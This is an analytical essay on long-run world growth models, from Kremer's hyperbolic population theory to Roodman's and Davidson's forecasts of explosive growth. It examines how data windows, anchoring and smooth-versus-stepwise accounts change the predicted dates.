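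These results rest on the population guesses whose weaknesses Guinnane and others documented. Kremer argued that random errors in them would, if anything, hide the pattern. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth over the following period looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow rapidly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Kremer also pointed out that filling gaps by assuming exponential growth would have biased the data toward a constant growth rate. These are good answers to random error and that type of interpolation, but they don't cover an error at one influential date, such as 1 CE.

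Kremer's regression line, extended to 8.2 billion people, gives population growth of 4.3% a year, about four times the actual rate. Kremer expected it to fail eventually, and a fuller version of the theory explains why. People can raise only so many children, so as technology speeds up, population growth can't keep pace and income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, this increases population growth further, but beyond some level, richer parents choose to have fewer children. Population growth then falls without any famine or overcrowding. In this version, the hyperbolic equation applies only until accelerating growth has raised incomes to that level.

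The theory allows values of B other than 1. If ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B falls to about two-thirds when α is two-thirds. Growth still accelerates because the number of inventors rises fast enough to make up for the smaller proportional gains.

### From population to output

Even if population growth slows as people get richer, output can still explode if people invest it in the inputs that produce it. Roodman gives an example with four inputs: labor, capital, skills and technology. The economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to invest, each input gains four units in the next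 generation instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. This triples every input, so output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

Most textbook growth models rule out this outcome by assumption. In the standard model, from the economist Robert Solow, technology and the labor force each grow at a fixed rate that output cannot affect, and this limits the growth of everything else. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into every input, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy tends to either explode or decay.

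Explosive growth is possible even if ideas become much harder to find. Roodman calculates from US data for 1930 to 2015 that each doubling of technology made a given investment in research about eight times less productive. His simulated economy would still grow explosively if the decline were much steeper.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that more output leads to more labor, which stopped being true in rich countries with the demographic transition. It therefore explains past acceleration better than it supports forecasts of future acceleration.

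### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's regression treats each period's departure from the line as a separate error with no effect on later periods, but real shocks have lasting effects. After the Black Death, there were fewer people to have ideas, so by Kremer's own theory, growth should have been slower for generations.

Roodman built a model in which shocks affect later growth. It starts with the size of the economy, adds the growth implied by the hyperbolic equation, and subtracts a small fraction for what wears out or gets lost. It then moves the result up or down by a random amount, and the new size becomes the starting point for the next step. An early invention makes the economy larger, which speeds up its growth and makes later inventions arrive sooner, while a plague does the reverse.

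In symbols, the change in output Y over a very short time dt is:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

The first term represents hyperbolic growth. The second represents loss, because Roodman's estimate of δ is slightly negative. In the last term, dW is a random step and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks mainly because it allows an exact solution, and he acknowledges that it may misjudge how much chance has mattered in history.

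Each run of the model gives a different history. Roodman plots twenty runs that start from the $1.6 billion economy of 10,000 BCE. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in some others, it has still not exploded by 5000 CE. The model therefore gives a probability for every level of output at every date. Roodman fitted the model by choosing the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the actual figures most likely, with each figure predicted from the one before. This method can handle a series whose first two figures are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. When Roodman tried it on simulated histories with a known B, its estimates of B varied by about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

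His preferred version, which produced the median explosion date of 2047, starts in 10,000 BCE and uses roughly one figure per decade after 1950. Its B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the forecast starts from actual output in 2019, the 95% confidence range for the date is 16 years either way. This range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make an explosion possible but not certain. But in the fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes that the equation is correct, so it is almost no help in judging whether an explosion will happen.

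The technical paper dates from June 2020, although Roodman did not post it on the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. The 2047 estimate therefore uses no data from after 2019.

### How well the curve fits recent growth

For output to explode in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5% a year, according to the shortcut with B at 0.55 and 28 years left. Average growth since 1973 was only 3.4%. Using that rate with the same B would put the explosion in about 2072, 25 years later. The dates differ because Roodman's model predicts future growth from the economy's size alone, not from its recent growth rate.

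Roodman's own tests show the same problem. When he fitted the model to the whole series, including the figures he was comparing it with, the fit looked excellent, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In a stricter test, he fitted the model only to the data before each date and compared its prediction with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and the four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

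If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly, with no run of high or low values. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The fit is good evidence that growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy over ten millennia, but much weaker evidence that it has done so over the last two centuries, which matter more for a forecast of the next thirty years.

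### Two meanings of "hyperbolic"

Some disagreements about whether growth has been hyperbolic are partly about what "hyperbolic" means. In the narrow sense, B is exactly 1, so the growth rate is proportional to output. Output then equals a constant divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which is the equation of a hyperbola. The broad sense covers any B above 0.

Kremer's simple theory and the 1960 formula are hyperbolic in the narrow sense, or very nearly. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is about eleven standard errors above 0 and nine below 1, so it strongly supports hyperbolic growth in the broad sense but rejects it in the narrow sense. Roodman's preferred estimate is for output and Kremer's is for population, but this does not explain the gap between them, because Roodman's estimate of B for population is also about half of Kremer's 1.03. The two also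 use different methods and cover different dates.

The value of B matters for forecasting even when everyone agrees that it is above 0. For growth to rise from 3% to 30%, the economy has to become ten times larger if B is 1 and about 66 times larger if B is 0.55.

### What an infinite result means

Solow distinguished between saying that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and saying that it will do so soon. The equation must stop being accurate at some point before the explosion date. Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out is about to become important.

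He suggests that the growth model leaves out three things. The first is the delay before people adopt new ideas, which the equation assumes spread instantly. A simulation with fixed time steps never reaches infinity, although its output still becomes enormous. The second is people's response to change, since the model keeps the rules for investment fixed however strange the economy becomes. The third is the supply of energy and natural resources.

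To explore the third, Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up natural resources that slowly renew themselves. The renewal brought the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as output took off, production used up the resources faster than they could recover, and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would probably react before the resources ran out. The simulation shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years, as ours has, without being on a path to infinite output.

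Roodman therefore reads the explosion date as a sign of instability. If growth depends on size, small changes can build on themselves, and output might soar, collapse, or do one after the other. These possibilities do not have equal support, because the acceleration comes from fitting the model to historical data, while the collapse comes from a separate simulation whose resource figures Roodman chose for illustration. In the fitted model, an economy of today's size has essentially no chance of shrinking to nothing, so the case for taking collapse seriously has to come from evidence about specific dangers, such as environmental damage or war.

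We also cannot tell from the equation when it will stop working. World growth has never averaged much more than 5% a year for long. With B at 0.55, the curve passes 5% about 36 years before it reaches infinity, so the growth rates it predicts after that point lie outside past experience. If the explosion date is 2047, growth should have passed 5% in about 2011.

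## Changing where the record starts and ends

The 2047 explosion date comes from one of four versions of the same output series. Roodman started the record in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 used either every yearly figure or roughly one per decade. He fitted the same equation to all four versions, using the same method.

| Record starts | Figures after 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion date (standard error) |
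|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 100 | 0.52 | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 38 | 0.63 | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 97 | 0.43 | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 35 | 0.55 | 2047 (8 years) |

The forecast dates for explosive growth span 32 years. Adding 990,000 years of prehistory brings the date forward by 13 years with yearly data since 1950 and by 6 years with ten-yearly data. Switching from yearly to ten-yearly data brings it forward by 19 years with the prehistory and by 26 years without it. The sampling interval since 1950 therefore affects the forecast more than adding the prehistory does, although it is a less conspicuous choice.

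### Yearly or ten-yearly figures

Sampling frequency matters because it changes how much of the evidence is recent. In the yearly version that starts in 10,000 BCE, 70 of the 97 observations date from 1950 or later, compared with 8 of the 35 in the ten-yearly version.

The model allows for uneven spacing, so the extra yearly figures would do no harm if it were correct. But Roodman worries that the economy may swing around a trend, so that a fast year tends to precede a slower one. Yearly data would then mix this short-term pattern into the estimate of long-term growth. Because the pattern would appear only in the modern part of the record, where output is highest, it would make large economies look less prone to fast growth and lower the estimate of B. He therefore "mildly" prefers the ten-yearly version.

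That argument is good for business cycles, which last a few years, but weaker for the slower growth since 1973, which has lasted nearly half a century and may be the most relevant evidence about the next half-century. Roodman's statistical tests don't settle the matter. The yearly versions fail both the test for an even spread of results and the test for runs of high or low values. The ten-yearly versions pass the first test, perhaps only because they have so few observations, but fail the second.

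### Starting before language

The three oldest figures, for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, have a much larger effect on what the model implies about the past. With these figures and yearly modern data, the model gives an economy starting in 1 million BCE a 98% chance of never exploding. In the preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE, that chance is about 1 in 6 billion.

Comparing output at the start of each record with the model's break-even level explains all four results. Growth depends on the economy's size, while losses take a small, fixed fraction of output. The two cancel out at the break-even level, and below it the economy tends to shrink. This level equals (−δ/s)^(1/B), where δ is the loss rate (a negative number) and s is the constant in the growth equation.

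| Version | Output at the start | Break-even output | Chance of never exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE, yearly | $50 million | $77 million | 98% |
| 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | $50 million | $45 million | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE, yearly | $1,600 million | $1,158 million | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly | $1,600 million | $69 million | 1 in 6 billion |

With yearly data, dropping the three oldest figures lowers the chance that growth never explodes from 98% to 15%. The chance falls to almost zero only when the data are also ten-yearly. The two middle percentages are very imprecise, since each has a standard error of more than 50 percentage points.

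Roodman simulated 99 histories from the version that gives 98%. One exploded within a quarter of a million years, and the rest dwindled. He offers two possible explanations. One is that our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, and only the descendants of lucky ancestors are around to study the question. The other is that the model is wrong to apply the same four numbers to the periods before and after language emerged, because ideas spread much faster once people had language. He takes the second possibility as a reason to start the record in 10,000 BCE.

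This justifies dropping the two oldest figures but not the third, because 25,000 BCE is well after the usual date for the origin of language. Roodman's other reason, that figures from before 10,000 BCE are especially conjectural, applies to all three. The $50 million starting point rests on Deevey's guess of 125,000 people. Whether the model makes human survival look extremely unlikely depends partly on that guess. The forecast from today doesn't depend on it, because an economy of the 2019 size is virtually certain to explode in all four versions.

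### Starting later

We can also discard the ancient data altogether. Davidson refitted the model to output series that started in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every version predicted that growth would eventually become explosive. He points out that this was bound to happen, since the model extrapolates an acceleration from any period over which growth rose on average. Later starting dates gave later median dates for explosive growth, and the chance of it by 2100 was above 50% only when the data began in 1300 or earlier.

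A forecaster who distrusts every estimate from before the Middle Ages can therefore still get a high probability of explosive growth from this model. But a record that starts in 1300 contains only one large acceleration, the Industrial Revolution. The forecast depends on assuming that this acceleration follows a general rule, with little earlier evidence for that rule.

The starting date also matters if population growth switched from one curve to another. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) describes population growth as a series of hyperbolic stretches. Between 500 BCE and 500 CE, population moved from a fast hyperbolic path to a much slower one. Between 1200 and 1400 it moved to a slightly faster path, and around 1950 it began to leave that path for an unknown one. On this reading, a single curve fitted from 10,000 BCE onward averages over paths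 that had different explosion dates.

The first change in the growth trend, however, comes around 1 CE, and the population data for that period are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up or slowed down. The data for the change around 1950 are much better.

### Other series over the same period

Roodman also kept the dates fixed, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with ten-yearly figures after 1950, and changed what he measured.

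| Series | B | Median explosion date (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 | 2047 (8 years) |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 (48 years) |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 (5 years) |
| Income per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 (43 years) |

Output and population have almost the same B, so the 128-year gap between their dates comes mostly from the slowdown in population growth. The two series for income per person have a higher B because income was nearly flat for millennia and then rose suddenly. A smooth curve fits that shape badly. In both versions, the typical simulated history starting from the incomes of 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE, so their modern dates deserve little weight.

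With data only up to 2000, replacing Roodman's output series with DeLong's moved the median explosion date from 2031 to 2022. Extending Roodman's series to 2019 gives a median of 2047, so 19 more years of data moved the forecast explosion 16 years later.

With B at 0.595, the estimate from the shorter record, a curve that reaches infinity in 2031 implies that output grew nearly fivefold between 2000 and 2019, but it actually doubled.

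### What the later years add

The 2000 cutoff fits a wider pattern in Roodman's stricter test, in which output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913 and surprisingly low from 1990 on. Davidson puts output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

If the model were right, each of the 14 dates tested would have a 10% chance of landing above the 90th percentile, and at least three such results in a row would occur somewhere among the 14 about 1% of the time. At least four results in a row below the 30th percentile would occur about 6% of the time. These odds are rough because we chose the cutoffs after seeing the results, but they suggest that the industrial acceleration is harder to reconcile with the model than the recent slowdown. Davidson likewise calls the recent figures only a moderate reason to distrust the model.

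He finds a larger conflict in the leading economies. In the fit to French income per person, every figure after 1870 is below the median prediction, and most are between the 20th and 35th percentiles. He judges from graphs of income and output in the United States, England and France that growth clearly accelerates in data starting in 1700 or 1800, but shows very little sign of accelerating in data starting around 1900. Several changes should have helped growth accelerate in the 20th century. Women and Black Americans entered jobs that had been closed to them, education improved, and rich countries spent a rising share of their output on research.

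World growth has stalled before and then sped up, which is the usual reason for treating the present slowdown as a pause. Davidson compares the episodes:

| Slowdown | Length | Growth in output meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 years | 1.7-fold |
| World, 1200–1400 | 200 years | None |
| World, 1970–2020 | 50 years | 5.4-fold |
| Leading economies, since about 1900 | 120 years | 10- to 15-fold |

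In this model, growth depends on the size of the economy, so the relevant measure of a slowdown is how much output has risen without growth speeding up. The recent slowdown is short in years but the largest on record by this measure, which suggests a lasting cause more than a run of bad luck.

### The demographic transition as a break

Ending the record before the slowdown would improve the fit, and birth rates provide evidence, separate from the growth figures, that conditions had changed. Without such evidence, choosing that endpoint would be cheating.

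According to Davidson, the feedback loop in which more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas, broke in developed countries around 1880, when extra output began to make people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Capital and technology still grew with output, but labor no longer did, and those two inputs alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

This explains why growth stopped accelerating. To explain why it then held steady, Davidson turns to models in which each improvement in technology takes more research than the last. In these models, growth stays constant as long as the number of researchers grows exponentially, which it did for most of the 20th century. He gives about a 75% probability that models of this type explain recent growth. They imply that growth will slow during this century, because slower population growth will slow growth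 in the number of researchers.

Roodman raises a problem with explanations based on population. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Defenders can reply that growth depends more on the number of researchers than on the number of people, and that a growing share of people went into research. This works for the past century, but the share can't rise forever.

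Another version of the argument looks at the whole world and puts the break around 1960. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking, with interruptions, for millennia, and then it stopped shrinking. In Roodman's series, world population growth averaged 0.8% a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.9% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.5% from 1973 to 2019. If people are the source of new ideas, output growth should have stopped rising when population growth did, and the two did stop rising at about the same time.

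The two dates, 1880 and 1960, are compatible because they apply to different places. Fertility fell first in the rich countries, which produced most new technology, and their income growth leveled off within a few decades. Elsewhere, population boomed until the 1960s and poorer countries began to catch up, so world output kept accelerating for another eighty years. A forecaster using income in the leading economies should therefore test a break around 1880, and one using world output should test a break around 1960. The earlier break has better causal support, since its date comes from a change in family size rather than from a search for the bend in the growth curve.

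If we accept either break, the slow growth since then no longer counts against the theory of why growth accelerated before. But the fitted curve also stops being a forecast, because the condition that produced the acceleration is missing. It instead describes what might happen if something, such as AI, restored the loop, and we can't use it to predict when that will happen.

### Starting from actual growth

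Even if there was no break, recent growth has been slower than the model implies. For an explosion in 2047, the shortcut requires growth of 6.5% in 2019, and Davidson's median prediction from the full model is 7.1%. Actual growth over the previous two decades was about 3.5%.

He traces the error to the model's assumption that the recent shortfall is a random departure from the curve that will vanish at once. The model correctly extrapolates from the past that growth tends to rise as output rises, but this assumption leads it to predict an immediate jump back to the curve, when in fact a slow decade tends to be followed by another.

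The simplest correction, called anchoring, is to keep B and start from actual recent growth. The table shows the results for the four versions of the record and for the one that ends in 2000. Recent growth is 3.5% for the records that end in 2019 and 3.1%, the average since 1973, for the record that ends in 2000.

| Version | Growth implied at the end of the record | Median explosion date | Date anchored to recent growth |
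|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE, yearly | 4.7% | 2060 | 2074 |
| 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 7.2% | 2041 | 2064 |
| 10,000 BCE, yearly | 4.3% | 2073 | 2086 |
| 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly | 6.5% | 2047 | 2071 |
| 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly, ending in 2000 | 5.4% | 2031 | 2054 |

Anchoring delays every date by 13 to 24 years. The yearly versions need less correction because they already contain more information about recent growth. Roodman's preference for ten-yearly data does not account for this advantage. The yearly versions also give later dates than the ten-yearly ones.

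An anchored date depends on when the forecaster makes the calculation. With B at 0.55, a forecaster in 1973 who used average growth since 1950 would have predicted an explosion in 2010. A forecaster in 2019 would have predicted 2071. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Starting from that rate gives about 2085, though a single year's growth is a weak basis for a forecast. The predicted date has moved 14 years later in the seven years since 2019, whereas on a true hyperbolic path it would not have moved.

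### Davidson's growth multiplier model

Davidson built a more careful version of the anchored forecast, which he calls the growth multiplier model. It works as follows:

1. Divide the history of world output into periods in each of which output grew by the same factor, r. He uses 1.6, so each period ends when the economy is 60% larger.
2. Calculate average growth in each period, and divide it by average growth in the period before. This ratio is the growth multiplier. If growth goes from 2% to 3%, the multiplier is 1.5.
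3. Start from current growth, draw one of the historical multipliers at random, and multiply. The result is growth in the next period.
4. Repeat until growth passes 30%, then run the whole simulation many times.

Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time output doubled. If that pattern continues from a rate of 3.5% in 2019, output takes about 20 years to double. Growth then rises to 4.9%, and the next doubling takes 14 years. The following rates are 6.9%, 9.6%, 13%, 19% and 26%, with doublings that take 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 years. Growth passes 30% after seven doublings, or about 65 years, which is around 2084.

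With all historical periods equally likely to be drawn, the full model gives a median of 2082 for the start of explosive growth, defined as the first year of growth above 30%. Roodman's model puts it about 40 years earlier, in 2043, a few years before its curve reaches infinity.

It also makes the forecast much less certain. The 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, compared with 2034 to 2065 in Roodman's model. The early end hardly moves, because a few high multipliers in a row can still produce an explosion quickly. The late end moves by centuries because a low multiplier has lasting effects. If the model draws a multiplier of 0.5, the growth rate halves, the next period takes about twice as long, and all later growth starts from the lower rate.

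Davidson thinks the truth lies between the two models. In one, a slow period affects the next period's growth only by leaving the economy smaller, while in the other it lowers growth in every later period by the full amount. He expects some return to the long-run trend, which would put the median between 2043 and 2082, but he did not build a model of that kind. He also concedes that the growth multiplier model has little theory behind it. That model does not account for the demographic transition, since it still samples multipliers from periods when the feedback loop between output and population operated.

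### How much weight to give old data

Choosing a starting date gives full weight to every observation after it and none to those before. Davidson used a more gradual discount, which reduced an observation's weight by a fixed proportion for each halving of output going back in time. With a discount of 0.9, a period when the economy was half as large counts 90% as much, and one when it was a quarter as large counts 81% as much.

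The table shows the weight of three dates compared with 2000, and how far each discount delays the median date of explosive growth.

| Discount | Weight of 1940 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay with r = 1.6 | Delay with r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 23% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 21 years | 10 years |
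| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 46 years | 19 years |

Davidson prefers a discount of 0.9, which moves the median date from 2082 to 2093. The model then gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 70% chance by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never happens. He rejects discounts of 0.8 or lower because they make a forecast for the whole century depend overwhelmingly on the last fifty years.

How steeply to discount older data depends on how relevant one thinks it is, and someone who thinks the economy changed permanently in 1880 or 1960 would reasonably choose a much steeper discount. The median forecast then becomes sensitive to r. The steepest discount he tried delays the median by 190 years if r is 1.6 but by only 34 years if r is 2. He suspects that shorter periods pick up the slower growth of the 2010s, which a steep discount then magnifies. With no discount, any r between 1.05 and 3 keeps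 the median within about 10 years of 2082.

Even with the steep discounts, growth in the simulations tends to rise over the long term, because the slowdown since the 1970s is mild compared with the increases before it. Weighting therefore affects when this model predicts explosive growth much more than whether it does.

Roodman gives ancient data less weight because ancient output is poorly measured, while Davidson does so because ancient growth may have little bearing on modern growth. Both concerns apply to the same figures, so a forecaster who shares them would discount the distant past more heavily than either did.

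### Reporting several windows

Since no single window is clearly right, a forecast from long-run history should show how its answer changes across reasonable ones. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the windows before fitting the model, and justify each boundary with something other than the growth figures. The arrival of language, the first reliable income records and the fall in birth rates all qualify. A better fit does not.
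2. Change one boundary at a time. For world output, that could mean starting in 10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 1300, and ending in 1960, 2000 and the latest year, with both yearly and ten-yearly modern data.
3. For each window, report B and its standard error, the growth rate the fit implies for the final year, and the actual rate. Then give the explosion date with and without anchoring.
4. For each window that ends in the past, compare the prediction with what happened next.
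5. Report the full range before any average, and state the weights behind an average. Keep windows that end before a suspected break separate, because their dates apply only if the old feedback returns.

For Roodman's four versions, the third step gives dates from 2041 to 2073 without anchoring and from 2064 to 2086 with it. The fourth step shows that the version ending in 2000 implied growth of 5.4% that year and faster growth afterwards, but actual growth averaged 3.7% over the next 19 years.

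## Testing whether growth rose smoothly or in steps

Fitting a curve to each window so far has meant assuming that one rule links the economy's size to its growth. If growth rose in steps, a curve fitted across a step would make a single jump look like a trend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel imagines an economy that doesn't grow until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to this economy's history gives a scale exponent (B) significantly above 0, which implies a future explosion, even though the growth rate changed only once.

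### Four accounts of the same record

Christiano and Roodman both replied to Garfinkel at length in the comments on his post. Four accounts of growth came up in the exchange.

| Account | Growth between early farming and 1500 | The Industrial Revolution | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous acceleration | Rises with the size of the economy, with noise | A steep part of one long climb | More acceleration, if the feedback still works |
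| Constant rates with jumps | Steady | A jump to a new rate | Steady growth until another jump |
| Eras that slow down | Falls as the era ages | A breakthrough | A slowdown until another breakthrough |
| Irregular growth under a ceiling | Surges and declines with no trend | A higher ceiling | Depends on the new ceiling |

Hanson's growth modes are the clearest example of constant rates with jumps. Garfinkel thought the last account was the most likely alternative to continuous acceleration. China's population illustrates it, rising from 66 million in 1000 to 115 million in 1200 and then falling to 81 million by 1400, in the figures Kremer took from McEvedy and Jones.

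The smooth and stepwise accounts also overlap. The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the exchange, pointed out that any single improvement, such as replacing plows with tractors, has a large effect at first and then a smaller one as fewer farms are left to change. A series of such improvements looks like smooth growth if they come close together and like stagnation with interruptions if they are far apart. So the dispute is partly over whether a few steps were much larger than the rest.

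### Garfinkel's case for a one-time step

Everyone in the exchange agreed that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, so evidence that this continued an older trend has to come from earlier centuries. Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to McEvedy and Jones's population figures from 10,000 BCE, adding one later date at a time. B was not significantly above 0, the value for constant growth, until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes 0 and nearly reaches the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population, so it hardly distinguishes a step from a gentler acceleration.

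The result also depends on how much weight each period gets. Kremer gave longer periods more weight and found a significant link between population and its growth at every date after 4000 BCE. When Garfinkel weighted periods by length, he also found B significantly above 0 for most of the record, but mainly because of the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, B was not significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Since people first adopted farming during those five millennia, a step increase in growth at that transition would explain the observation just as well.

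Most of Garfinkel's evidence comes from outside the growth figures. Britain produced a very large share of the period's key inventions, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. South Korea has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, so bad institutions can hold growth down for decades, and every country may once have faced such barriers. Limited energy was another barrier. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and they could not store or move the power of a waterwheel.

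Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of how these barriers fell. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and coal was cheap enough to run them profitably. Invention then became profitable enough to sustain itself. In this account, a slow buildup leads to a tipping point, after which growth works differently.

### Christiano's replies

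Christiano did not think that discarding the noisy population figures for 1 to 1500 favored steps, because an account with three constant growth rates has more parameters than a smooth curve and should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that people believe in discrete revolutions because of a folk sense of history, and that Garfinkel could not rely on that folklore while dismissing the population figures as guesswork.

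Garfinkel answered that historians' narratives draw on much more than estimates of world output, though he granted that historians disagree about much. He thought most prominent economic historians saw the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked. But Kremer wrote in 1993 that many economic historians stressed continuity rather than a discontinuous revolution. Expert opinion is weak evidence for a step in growth if two careful readers can describe it so differently.

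Christiano's strongest argument is based on the years since 1500, for which the data are better. World growth rose in stages from about 0.3% a year before 1820 to nearly 5% after 1950, and a model with one growth rate for the farming era and one for the industrial era fits such a gradual rise poorly.

Suppose an industrial sector growing by 4% a year takes over from a farm economy growing by 0.1%. Industry's share of output rises from 10% to 90% in about 113 years, and total growth rises from 0.5% to 3.6% a year. This is close to what happened after 1820, but it does not explain the three centuries before, when output already grew nearly four times as fast as its average over the previous fifteen centuries. Garfinkel attributes much of that earlier growth to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which let farmers use land unsuitable for wheat or rice. He sees no reason to expect a tidy pattern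 from a transition that spreads unevenly across countries.

Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about Britain and China. Christiano considered a gap of a few centuries between countries ordinary noise, and thought China might well have industrialized a few centuries after Europe. Garfinkel cited estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. Because countries can use one another's inventions, Kremer's theory doesn't require the most populous country to lead, which makes the theory harder to refute with one country's history.

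These arguments depend on which years one counts as evidence. Christiano expects accelerations to come once every so many doublings of output, so he gives more weight to periods with more doublings. In Roodman's series, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. On that measure, the last five centuries provide slightly more evidence than the previous 115. Someone who expects accelerations once every so many years would give nearly all the weight to the earlier period, where the figures are worst.

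Christiano conceded that a step at farming makes sense. If people get food from both foraging and farming, but only the farmed part keeps growing, the overall growth rate changes when farming overtakes foraging. He knew of no equally compelling explanation for a step at industry, although the data for that period are better. Garfinkel listed energy, education, finance, law and attitudes to progress as possible causes, but Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change less likely unless something explains why everything on it changed together.

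### How to decide which model fits better

Roodman objected that neither side had said what a good fit would be. Any curve can be made to fit the output data if an error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. To compare models, we have to state how large the errors should be and how they should behave.

A small example shows how a penalty for extra parameters works. Take ten periods of growth. A smooth model has two fitted numbers, s and B. A model with two jumps has five, three growth rates and two dates. One common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), combines error and complexity:

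score = n × ln(total squared error / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of fitted numbers, and a lower score is better.

| | Smooth model | Two jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | 2 | 5 |
| Total squared error | 12 | 7 |
| Error part of the score | 1.8 | −3.6 |
| Penalty | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Score | 6.4 | 7.9 |

The model with jumps fits the data much more closely than the smooth model but still scores worse. With ten observations, it would need to have half the smooth model's squared error to score better. With 35, the number in Roodman's preferred series, a reduction of about 26% would be enough. Christiano's objection therefore raises the standard for a step model but does not rule one out.

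The formula assumes independent errors. Suppose the smooth model predicts too little growth in five consecutive periods and then too much in the next five. If five errors of each kind fell in random order, all of one kind would come before all of the other only once in 126 times. Such a pattern suggests that the model omits something, such as a step, although it could also come from a shock with lasting effects, such as a plague. The pattern also means that the ten observations contain less information than ten independent ones would, so the score is unreliable.

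Kremer checked for this using the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighboring errors are unrelated and approaches 0 when they are alike. In the example, it would be 0.4 if the errors were all the same size. Kremer's main regressions on the full record gave 1.10 and 0.84, so his smooth model has correlated errors. Allowing for breaks at 200 BCE and 1970 raised the figure to 1.73 for the years between. Kremer suggested that settlement of new land and human evolution might explain the break at 200 BCE. But McEvedy and Jones also switched from archaeological evidence to adding up regional estimates at that date, so the break may come from their change in method.

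Kremer also looked for a break at 1800. He found no sign of one in the full record, but could find one if the data ended in 1960. He thought research may have become more productive around 1800, or a group of related inventions may have arrived together. The later slowdown in population growth pulls the fitted relationship down and can hide an earlier jump, so whether industrialization appears as a separate transition in his data depends partly on whether that slowdown is included.

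### Would steps make another acceleration less likely?

Roodman was open to the idea that growth rose in steps, and put significant weight on the possibility that no more will come. But he did not think that accepting this idea should by itself lower the odds of another step. Hanson extrapolated from past steps and also expected very rapid growth. Garfinkel mostly agreed. He thought a forecaster who sees two past steps should put the probability of at least one more above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic curve implies.

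Roodman also objected on theoretical grounds. Adding several exponential curves together, as Hanson did, implies that a tiny industrial economy already existed 12,000 years ago and took a long time to become visible. Roodman wanted equations in which the present state of the economy produces the next jump, but had seen no simple ones. Garfinkel pointed to models in which an industrial sector takes over once technology reaches a certain level. These can explain one jump, but they give no reason to expect a series of them. A forecaster who treats industrialization as a step therefore has a plausible account of the past, but no longer has the mechanism that justified using the smooth curve to forecast.

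### Population surges in different regions

If farming raised growth in steps, the evidence should be clearest in individual regions. A team led by Stephen Shennan gathered more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates from Neolithic Europe and divided them among 12 areas of Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and Scandinavia. According to Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, the team found "dramatic oscillations" in population, although other researchers have criticized the method. Complexity Science Hub's *Population Has Not Only Grown* reports that researchers now regard declines as common among early farmers, and that possible causes include climate, overuse of resources, war and disease.

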